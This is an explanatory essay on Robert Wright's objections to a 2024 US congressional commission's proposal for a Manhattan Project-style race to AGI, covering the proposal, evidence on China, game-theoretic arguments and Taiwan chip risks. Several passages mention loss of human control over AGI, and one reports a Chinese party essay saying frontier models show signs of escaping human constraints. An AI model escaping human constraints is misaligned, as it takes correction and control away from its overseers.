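# Robert Wright's criticism of the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI

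## What did the commission recommend, and what came of it?

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government program, in the style of the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, to reach artificial general intelligence before China does. The American writer Robert Wright opposes such a race because he thinks it provokes China and makes catastrophe more likely. His opposition draws on his book *Nonzero* (1999), which gave his NonZero Newsletter its name and uses game theory to interpret human history. A situation is non-zero-sum if both sides can gain together or lose together, and zero-sum if one side's win is the other's loss. Wright argued that societies grew larger and more complex by finding ways to secure joint gains. A good part of his disagreement with the commission is over whether AI is zero-sum or non-zero-sum.

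Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and AI ability grows rapidly. A country where that happened first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could defeat or coerce every rival. Its rivals would therefore have reason to act early. This resembles the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response then threatens the first.

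### The commission

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 as part of the legislative branch. Its mandate, which USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) restates, is to investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, and to report every year with recommendations. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations at about the same time, and that after approving both, it wanted somebody to keep an eye on China and the executive branch.

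The Democratic and Republican leaders in the House and the Senate each choose three of the twelve commissioners. The commissioners hold about six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and publish recommendations. They cannot pass laws, fund programs or give orders to agencies. A recommendation takes effect only if Congress enacts it or the president carries it out using powers he already has.

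All twelve commissioners voted for the 2024 report, so the proposal had the support of appointees of both parties. It is less clear how much the vote shows about their support for the AGI item in particular, because they voted on the whole report, which has 32 recommendations. The commissioners marked ten of these as most important. The AGI item is first on that list, and the second item is about customs duty on parcels worth less than $800.

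### What the commissioners asked Congress to do

The proposal in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) consists of two sentences and two bullet points. The commissioners ask Congress to "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which they define as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The trade news site MeriTalk quoted the verb as "usurp".) The definition contains two different standards. A system that equaled an ordinary person in every domain would meet the first but not the second, and the people running the program would need to know which standard counts as winning the race.

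In its first bullet point, the commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies mostly rely on annual appropriations, so it is hard for them to commit to a supplier beyond the current year. A multiyear contract lets a company build a data center knowing it can count on the demand.

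The second would have the secretary of defense give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950. An American company that receives an order with either rating must normally accept it, fill it before unrated commercial orders when they conflict, and pass the rating on to its suppliers. DX orders also take priority over the more common DO orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few of the most urgent programs. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave it to MRAPs, armored trucks meant to protect troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

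For AI, the rating would mean that makers of chips, transformers or cooling equipment served the project's data centers first and let everyone else wait. It would move the project up the queue without making the queue any shorter. It also has a geographical limit. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design, as the commissioners themselves note, and an American priority rating does not bind a factory in Taiwan. (Nvidia, as an American seller, would still have to hand out the chips it received in the order the rating sets.)

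The commissioners name no budget, date or agency to run the program, whereas the original Manhattan Project had an army general in charge and cost about $2 billion in 1940s money. They do not say whether the government or its contractors would own the resulting system. They also set no safety conditions, such as tests a system must pass before anyone uses it, protection against theft, or a point at which to stop if the developers could not control what they had built. Martina and Tong (2024) also noted in their Reuters story, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

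### The evidence about China

The report's third chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), contains the supporting evidence, and on AI it mostly describes an American lead. The United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and models, while China was having "mixed success". One estimate the commissioners cite put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67 percent of the world cloud market, and China's three biggest providers had about 8 percent.

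Some figures show China gaining. Its share of "elite" AI researchers, the top 2 percent, rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent. The commissioners also describe heavy state spending on chips, a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Chinese military's purchases of AI for drones and surveillance.

All of this is evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, but not that it has a crash program for AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely immediately pointed out that the report mentions AGI only where it recommends an American program. A page in the same chapter covers safety diplomacy, including China's attendance at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 where American and Chinese officials compared views of AI risk. The commissioners call this engagement "surface-level",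 note that China would not commit to limits on military AI, and make no use of the talks in their AGI proposal.

### The commissioners' reasons

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He said countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He thought energy was a serious bottleneck for training large models, and suggested that a public-private partnership could, for example, speed up permits for data centers.

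Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, made a different argument in an interview that he and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, gave Axios (2025) the following February. He told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He thought AGI was "the direction that everyone is headed", and he wanted the United States to be the first mover. Schriver said that Americans being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead would concern him more than light regulation did. He did not think the Trump administration was "completely allergic" to AI rules.

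The difference between Helberg and Kuiken matters for judging Wright's criticism because evidence that China was not racing in 2024 would answer Helberg but not Kuiken. Helberg made a factual claim about what China was doing, which the report he had signed does not support. Kuiken's case rests on how little Americans can know about Chinese progress and how much a surprise might harm them. It gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, at a time when China was supposed to be a year or two behind. But by Kuiken's reasoning, no finding about China would make it safe to stop assuming the worst, and a planner in Beijing could reason the same way about the United States.

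Axios also asked Kuiken whether humans might lose control of AGI. Most of his answer was about which government should have it, and he preferred the US: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said people would have to confront them.

He was relaxed about how the program would be carried out. He said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had with industry, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

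### What became of the proposal

Congress appears not to have enacted any part of the recommendation. It did, however, direct the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the most advanced forms of AI, including AGI, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The committee is to study where the technology is going and what the Pentagon's policy should be, but has no mandate to build anything.

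The commission's focus shifted in 2025. The first of its ten priorities was a new federal body for "economic statecraft", according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the commission also wanted another national technology goal, a "quantum first" target for 2030 covering cryptography, drug discovery and materials science.

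*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published in March 2026 by one of the commission's analysts, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary and compares it with the Chinese term usually translated as AGI. In Chinese policy, Luong writes, the term means broadly capable AI that industries can adapt to their own uses, and the AI does not have to rival the human mind. The paper describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap open models through factories and services, but leaves open whether Beijing prefers that strategy or adopted it because it lacked chips. A staff paper does not commit the commissioners, but this one fits poorly with a proposal that treats the contest as a race to build a single machine.

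The USCC released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18, 2026, with a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". By then Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI program to Axios, were the commission's chair and vice chair. Yet Radio Free Asia's news summary of the report, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), does not list such a program among the AI recommendations. The summary may be incomplete, but it would probably have mentioned a renewed call for a Manhattan Project. The commissioners want independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) before Americans use them in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. They also want exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs for wafers, memory and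 packaging. Like the DX rating, the chip rule is a way of giving American buyers priority for scarce hardware.

The Energy Department, which descends from the original Manhattan Project, took up the phrase more actively. During 2025 the department and its secretary, Chris Wright (not to be confused with Robert Wright), began calling AI the next Manhattan Project and said the United States would win it. This was only a slogan until November 24, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the wartime project.

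Genesis resembles the commission's proposal in some ways. The government works with leading AI companies, and the White House presents the effort as part of a race for technological dominance. But building AGI is not its stated aim. Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to use it to train models and AI agents that speed up research in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The order gives the project neither a DX rating nor the sweeping contract authority the commissioners wanted, and an executive order cannot appropriate money.

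Congress had given the department $150 million in July 2025 to prepare its scientific data for AI and to start work on self-improving models for science and engineering. The work on self-improving models relates to the intelligence explosion, at least in name, but American companies were already spending far more on AI. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI infrastructure and other capital investment in 2025, more than two thousand times as much.

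## Why did Wright think such a program would raise the risk of catastrophe?

Wright's newsletter covered the commission's proposal within three days, but only paying subscribers can read the item. The issue of November 22, 2024, *Pete Hegseth's Islam Problem* (Wright, 2024), has "AGI Manhattan Project" in its subtitle. The free part covers Trump's nominee for defense secretary, the social network Bluesky and the war in Ukraine, and stops at news about AI in medicine, before the AGI item.

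His other output from those weeks adds little. No title in the NonZero Newsletter's *Sitemap* for 2024 names the commission. On November 19, the day the commissioners published their report, Wright recorded *Elon vs Bluesky, Jake Paul vs Tyson, AI vs World Peace* (Wright and Bloom, 2024) with the psychologist Paul Bloom. Among other things, they discussed whether the military-industrial complex had conquered the AI industry. On November 22, he and two colleagues discussed that week's issue of the newsletter in *Bibi's Legal Troubles, Trump's Confirmation Struggles* (Wright, Day and Echols, 2024). The published notes for these podcasts do not mention the commission, and only subscribers can hear the last part of each. Anyone without a subscription therefore has to infer his objection from what he said about the AI race in general.

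Wright said most about this risk in a conversation with Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, recorded on November 26, a week after the commission reported. The second half of Wright's version, *AI and the China Question* (Wright and Labenz, 2024), is for subscribers, but Labenz posted the whole transcript for free as *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*. Neither man names the commission. They were discussing the race that some people in the AI industry wanted, so applying their points to the commission's program is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the commissioners asked for a program to race to AGI. Wright may also have had objections to the details, such as the missing safety conditions, that he did not raise with Labenz.

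### What Wright had already argued

Wright had made part of the case in June 2023. *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023) argues for a shift toward engagement with China as large as the shift toward containing the Soviet Union that George Kennan proposed in 1947. According to a summary of the Washington Post version, *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War* (Wright, 2023), international rules on AI would need "fine-grained and intrusive monitoring" and regular revision, and it is hard to see two countries in a cold war accepting that from each other. Wright cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whose "one hope" was that the United States and China would see they were in the same boat.

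Earlier in November 2024, Wright published an article, "AI Surrenders to the Military-Industrial Complex". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta had just agreed to let the American military use their language models. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's deal made Claude available on a Palantir platform with a security level up to "secret". Wright told Labenz that the deals were less important to the article than its explanation of why Anthropic's decision should have surprised nobody, despite the company's reputation for caution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already set out a foreign policy in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace".

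In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI quickly, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries, and isolates them until they are better off if they "give up competing with democracies". Wright complained that Amodei never says what this would require of China, including whether it would still be allowed to compete economically. Labenz wondered whether the Chinese regime was supposed to survive the deal.

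### Less time to test, and less to see

Wright told Labenz that a "manic AI arms race" would make developers feel compelled to create models "perhaps without adequate safety tests". In a declared race, time spent on testing lets the other side gain ground. He also expected the race to reduce transparency between the two countries. The two effects reinforce each other, because a worried government that cannot see its rival's progress will overestimate it. Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time is an example.

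Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Wright, although much of it concerns rivalry between companies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. Both companies had therefore stated in advance that a less careful competitor might be a reason to be less careful themselves. The clauses allow such changes but do not require them, and OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The competitor could also be another American company.

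The military has pushed in the same direction. Scientific American reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen their safeguards for use in the Pentagon's unclassified systems, and the Pentagon demanded that AI be available for "all lawful purposes". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says people are using the arms race to avoid safety and security scrutiny of military AI. But a company can relax its rules on what the military may do with a model without skipping tests of whether people can control it, and skipping those tests is the failure that matters most to Wright's argument.

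Competition with China has also been a convenient argument against AI rules for people who may have opposed them anyway. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his stated reasons were about its design. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can hardly have been his reason.

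The example closest to Wright's claim comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes an American declaration weakening the case for caution in China.

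It is still unclear how much difference a government program would make. In a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between superpowers and one among a handful of companies. The companies would be short of time even without a government program. Such a program might conceivably slow them down by putting their work under one authority, as the original Manhattan Project did with physicists. The commissioners instead proposed contracts with several companies and did not propose any required tests. Axios noted that neither Congress nor the incoming administration intended to regulate AI much at the time.

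### Disruption without disaster

Wright thinks his argument holds even if AI stays under human control, although he doesn't rule out its escaping. In a 2023 essay, he predicted big waves of unemployment, new ways for partisans to stoke tribal conflict, better tools for hackers, and new ways to draw vulnerable people into "dark worlds". He told Labenz that a country that joins an existential arms race is choosing to have all this sooner, with less time to adapt. He added, as a side point, that China's government might regulate AI more strictly because it is authoritarian, and that China could then win by being the more stable society.

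Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that the adverse effects the public feared, including unemployment, had "yet to materialize and may not". It is also unclear whether a government program would speed up this kind of harm, because a system that the Pentagon kept secret would put fewer people out of work than one that companies sold widely. Wright's point about disruption therefore seems to apply more to the commercial race than to the commission's program.

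### How the program would look from Beijing

Wright's argument about foreign policy starts from the security dilemma, which he told Labenz he had seen repeatedly. He had lived through the Cold War and thought Americans kept overestimating threats. He said neither Vietnam nor Iraq had threatened the United States. He thought the Biden administration's view that democracies were in an existential struggle with autocracies was partly self-fulfilling, because American sanctions push autocratic countries together and make them look like a single bloc.

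Labenz described how the suspicion builds up. Americans don't trust China, so they try to hold it back. They then expect China to resent this and act accordingly, and they plan for it. He pointed to an op-ed in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered a choice between AI with Western values and AI with autocratic values, with no third option. Labenz didn't see how Beijing could read such statements as anything but a threat to the regime. He also doubted that American AI development was benign from the Chinese government's point of view, in which case the threat would be partly real and better communication would not fix the problem.

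An AGI race is more dangerous than an ordinary arms race if AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei's plan depends on China recognizing that it is losing and accepting terms. So does the plan in "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. But a government that expects to be helpless in two years has a reason to act while it still can, which is how war broke out in a war game Labenz had just played.

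Labenz also said that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz had asked why TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan were still standing if the Chinese government shared American AI leaders' beliefs about how soon AGI will come. Mowshowitz answered that Beijing did not yet share those beliefs. If he is right, peace depends partly on Beijing doubting that AGI will come soon, and an American Manhattan Project would give Beijing a strong reason to stop doubting it.

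Some people much more hawkish than Wright reached a similar conclusion. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had warned in a paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", that a Manhattan Project for AGI could backfire. Weeks earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Schmidt is one of the people Wright blames for encouraging the chip controls. So a person can accept this part of Wright's argument without sharing his views on China. Wright later interviewed Hendrycks for *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* (Wright and Hendrycks) and thought the podcast so important that he emailed it to his newsletter's subscribers, which he doesn't usually do.

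### The Taiwan argument

Wright's most detailed example of a self-defeating policy is the chip controls, or "chip war". They serve the same goal as the commissioners' AGI recommendation, staying ahead of China, but are not part of it. *Has Biden’s Chip-War Chief Met Her Match?* (Wright, 2024) dates them to October 2022, when Biden restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The administration tightened the controls on December 2, 2024, two weeks after the commission's report. The Wire China's *Biden’s Legacy on U.S.-China Tech Competition and the Challenges Facing Trump* (2024) calls this a major escalation.

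Before the US export controls, both China and the West got their best AI chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Those factories would probably not survive a war over the island. American forces might bomb them as they retreated, or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could stop supporting the equipment. Both sides therefore stood to lose their supply, which Wright compares to mutually assured destruction. Now that the controls have cut China off, it has less to lose if the factories are destroyed. The controls have also pushed China to develop its own chip industry, so it might even have an advantage afterward.

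Wright imagined Chinese leaders reconsidering every year whether to attack Taiwan, noticing that American weapons were still arriving there, and caring a little less each time about TSMC. He was not predicting that China would simply blow up the company's factories. But he told Labenz that if Chinese leaders also came to believe AGI was near, they would have a further reason to attack, because the United States had no other source of the best chips. The commission's program would have depended on those factories, which are about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast.

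Wright had found only one other person who had written about this, Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology. In October 2024 they recorded a podcast with a segment on how the United States was making war over Taiwan more likely (Wright and Triolo, 2024). Wright made the argument again in January 2025 in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* (Wright, 2025), and complained that the foreign policy establishment had discussed it so little.

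"You can't argue with the game theory here," Wright told Labenz. I think the game theory shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Advanced chips are one of many things China would lose in a war. Wright conceded that an invasion would bring a "boatload of sanctions" on an economy already in trouble, and that China had many geopolitical reasons to hesitate. Labenz added that the world can't make cars without chips, and that many ordinary chips also come from Taiwan. If those costs alone are enough to deter China, removing the AI chips changes little. The controls may also hold back China's military AI, which is one of their purposes, and so make an invasion less likely to succeed.

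In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which TSMC makes, to approved customers in China. Conversely, then, by Wright's reasoning, each H200 that China buys gives it slightly more reason to leave Taiwan's factories alone.

### Racing as a game

Labenz compared the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both act selfishly. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers and is not Wright's. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first.

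| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both countries race and get 1 each, when they would each get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose that a country racing alone might well lose control of its AGI, and that this danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, getting 3 instead of 2. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by breaking it. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that holds back while the other races still gets 0.

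Which outcome they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability Americans assign to China holding back. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is more than one half. Kuiken's advice to assume the worst means setting *p* near zero, which makes racing the better choice in both versions of the game. An American Manhattan Project would give Beijing good reason to assume the worst too.

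People who disagree about the danger would assign different payoffs. Amodei expects a large reward for the coalition that gets ahead, so his payoff for a lone racer stays close to 4. Someone who thinks two hurried programs would probably end in disaster would lower the payoff for mutual racing too. If that payoff fell below 0 while the lone racer's stayed at 2, a country would do best to hold back regardless of what its rival did, and trust would no longer matter.

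### Who gains from fear of China

The table treats each country as a single player, but Wright thinks part of the trouble comes from inside the countries. American politicians "can get mileage out of scaring us", he told Labenz, and Altman can get subsidies that way. Altman used to say that Americans shouldn't base their AI decisions on what China might do. Wright thought it would have been shocking if Altman hadn't changed his mind, since Altman wanted government help with things like nuclear reactors.

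NonZero Newsletter's *Biden's Legacy Is a New Cold War*, an essay from late 2024, reports that congressional bills mentioned China as often in the first three months of 2023 as in all of 2017 and 2018. Republicans paid for 82 percent of the China-related campaign advertisements in 2020, but in 2024 Democrats ran more tough-on-China advertisements than Republicans did. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, with at least one in every policy proposal.

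Transformer also retells a story from The New Yorker in which Altman warned American intelligence officials as early as 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

A person who profits from a warning may still be right, though, and Transformer allows that some people who talk about a race believe in it. Not all companies benefit from confrontation, either. Nvidia makes money by selling chips and has called the export controls "misguided". Wright's point is more useful for explaining why a race would be hard to stop. Once Congress had signed multiyear contracts for an AGI program, the contractors would benefit from keeping up the fear of China.

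Wright still held this view in 2026, while promoting his book *The God Test*. He told Lawfare's podcast that the idea of a race with China was self-defeating, and on the China podcast Sinica he called "But China!" the talking point most likely to mislead people. He does not think the problem is only American. He told Labenz that Chinese leaders have domestic politics too, and in some ways fear public opinion more than elected politicians do.

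## Was China racing to AGI, and how would it answer an American crash program?

Wright's warning about provoking China matters less if China is already racing. In that case, American restraint would only give China the lead, which supporters of a race think would endanger every democracy.

### The case for racing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in military technology in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks the shorter lead could be enough because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military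 research in that time. He thinks the leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines.

He writes about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI" and does not claim that China was racing in 2024. He admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP". Like Kuiken, he wants Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort whether or not they can see one. He thinks such an effort could succeed. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip seemed to be only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar, and China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China could also steal technology it had not developed itself.

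Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is the most direct challenge to Wright. He agrees that a tight race would be very dangerous, but concludes that the United States should get far ahead. A country with a two-year lead can spend six months making its AI safe, which is impossible with a two-month lead. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break out and too afraid that the other would.

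This supports the commission's program only if the program would lengthen the American lead. The program might shorten it by prompting China to race. Aschenbrenner also expects China to "simply steal the key algorithmic ingredients for AGI" unless American labs become much more secure, and the commissioners asked for no protection against theft. By his reasoning, then, their program could have funded China's AGI as well as America's.

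Amodei, who proposed the coalition of democracies in 2024, is more worried about what an autocracy would do with powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he puts the CCP first on a list of those who might use AI to seize power. He fears that the leader in AI may get a "runaway advantage", and he isn't confident that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with such an advantage. Even if no country could conquer the others, autocrats with powerful AI might be almost impossible to overthrow at home.

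Amodei's first remedy is to stop selling China chips and the tools to make them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worries about a race, and that he fears two evenly matched countries with nothing to stop either from pushing ahead. Chip controls do not require a government program to build AGI, so someone could accept everything Amodei says about China and still see no need for the commission's proposal.

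### Looking for a Chinese Manhattan Project

On the day the commission's report came out, Garrison Lovely searched it for evidence behind Helberg's claim that China was racing. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, posted on his site Obsolete, he says he found almost no analysis of what China wanted from AI beyond a strong industry that could withstand American pressure.

The 2017 plan that hawks often cite aims for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars by Lovely's conversion. One market forecast for 2030 put the Chinese market at $155 billion and the world market at $827 billion. The target therefore looks like ordinary industrial growth, and would give China less than a quarter of the world market. These figures are good evidence of the plan's aims, but the Chinese government wrote it five years before ChatGPT, so they can't show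 what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

Lovely also found technical errors. The commission's report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and confuses ChatGPT with the models that run it. It describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". It also says that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text", apparently a garbled version of a definition by the consulting firm McKinsey. These mistakes make it harder to trust the commissioners' technical judgment, which they would need to assess whether a rival is close to AGI, though the mistakes have no bearing on China's intentions.

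Lovely compares the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks said the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. But American intelligence had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier. It judged 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Kuiken could just as easily cite that case. Lovely adds that he is not claiming that China wasn't rushing to build AGI.

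The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further in a comment that Lovely added to his article. Gwern summarized a podcast by Steve Hsu, whom he calls a long-time China hawk, about Hsu's meetings with investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met were confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and then make the money from it. "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project," Gwern wrote. This is a second-hand account of one traveler's conversations, and such a traveler could easily miss a secret program.

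Gwern's more lasting point is a question about what the United States would do after winning. Suppose it gets AGI a year before China, and Chinese leaders realize their mistake and start an emergency program of their own. The United States could try to wreck that program by hacking or bombing it, sell China access to its AGI, or enjoy a year of fast growth and then lose its lead. Gwern thinks the leaders of the original Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programs. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would have the United States use its lead to impose rules on everyone else, but a Chinese leader who heard that would have good reason not to wait for the Americans to win.

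### Does China want to export its system?

Wright thinks much of the fear of a Chinese lead rests on the assumption that China wants to impose its form of government on other countries. "There's no evidence of it," he told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. In his view, China will do business with anybody. It wants other countries in its economic zone and on its side in international institutions, but doesn't ask them to become authoritarian. He thinks Americans are projecting their own foreign policy onto China, since the United States does try to remake other countries, sometimes by force, as in Iraq.

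"No evidence" is too strong. Amodei points out that the CCP exports surveillance technology to other autocratic states, which helps their rulers stay in power. The party also helped pay for a school in Tanzania that trains officials from six African ruling parties. Wright himself mentioned that China pressures Hollywood studios over how films show its territorial claims, though he thought it could have reasons other than wanting to make Americans authoritarian. The evidence better fits a government that helps friendly autocrats and punishes critics abroad than one that tries to convert democracies to authoritarianism.

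Amodei also concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to his essay, calls this a strange reason to build American weapons, since repression at home doesn't by itself show a plan to attack anyone.

Amodei's essay gives Wright some support on projection. It proposes that democracies' intelligence services use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. In *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* (Nonzero, 2026), Wright suspects him of "a fairly broad comfort" with using military force against authoritarian countries, not only China.

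Still, China's present foreign policy may be a poor guide to what it would do with AGI. A government can show restraint because it is weak, and Amodei and Aschenbrenner are worried about a China that is no longer weak. For the same reason, Beijing may not be able to judge from present American policy what the United States would do with AGI.

### What had changed by late 2026

Some Chinese companies openly pursue AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said AGI was its goal before R1 made the company famous, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's first goal in February 2025. Chinese companies have also stayed close behind American labs. Labenz noted in November 2024 that DeepSeek had released a reasoning model about nine weeks after OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model of that kind. He thought this was more likely due to skill than theft.

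At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. American companies also had stronger models that they had not released, so outsiders, including the Chinese government, could not measure the full gap. The gap in chips is wider. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in making the most advanced chips in quantity. This evidence fits Hsu's view that China is following quickly, but it also fits the view that China is racing as hard as its chips allow.

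Luong's paper for the commission, published in March 2026, found that official Chinese policy focused mostly on spreading useful AI through industry. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Neither source describes a crash program for AGI, though a government might not announce one.

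Worry about losing control of AI has also spread to higher levels of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In July 2024 the CCP released a document that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the clearest sign yet that AI safety concerns had reached the top leadership. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

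An essay in a party journal does not commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in telling its rival to slow down. But the essay weakens the most reassuring explanation for China's behavior, which was that Beijing did not take an intelligence explosion seriously. Chinese leaders who take it seriously have more reason to negotiate, but also more reason to build AGI themselves or to stop the Americans from building it.

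### Why a rival might sabotage the program

At a Berkeley conference in November 2024, Labenz heard a former member of the national security establishment describe the path ahead as closer ties between government and AI companies, more domestic production, and the use of every available means to hold China back. When Labenz asked how China would respond, the speaker said he didn't have a good answer. His best hope was that Trump, who likes deals, would eventually make one.

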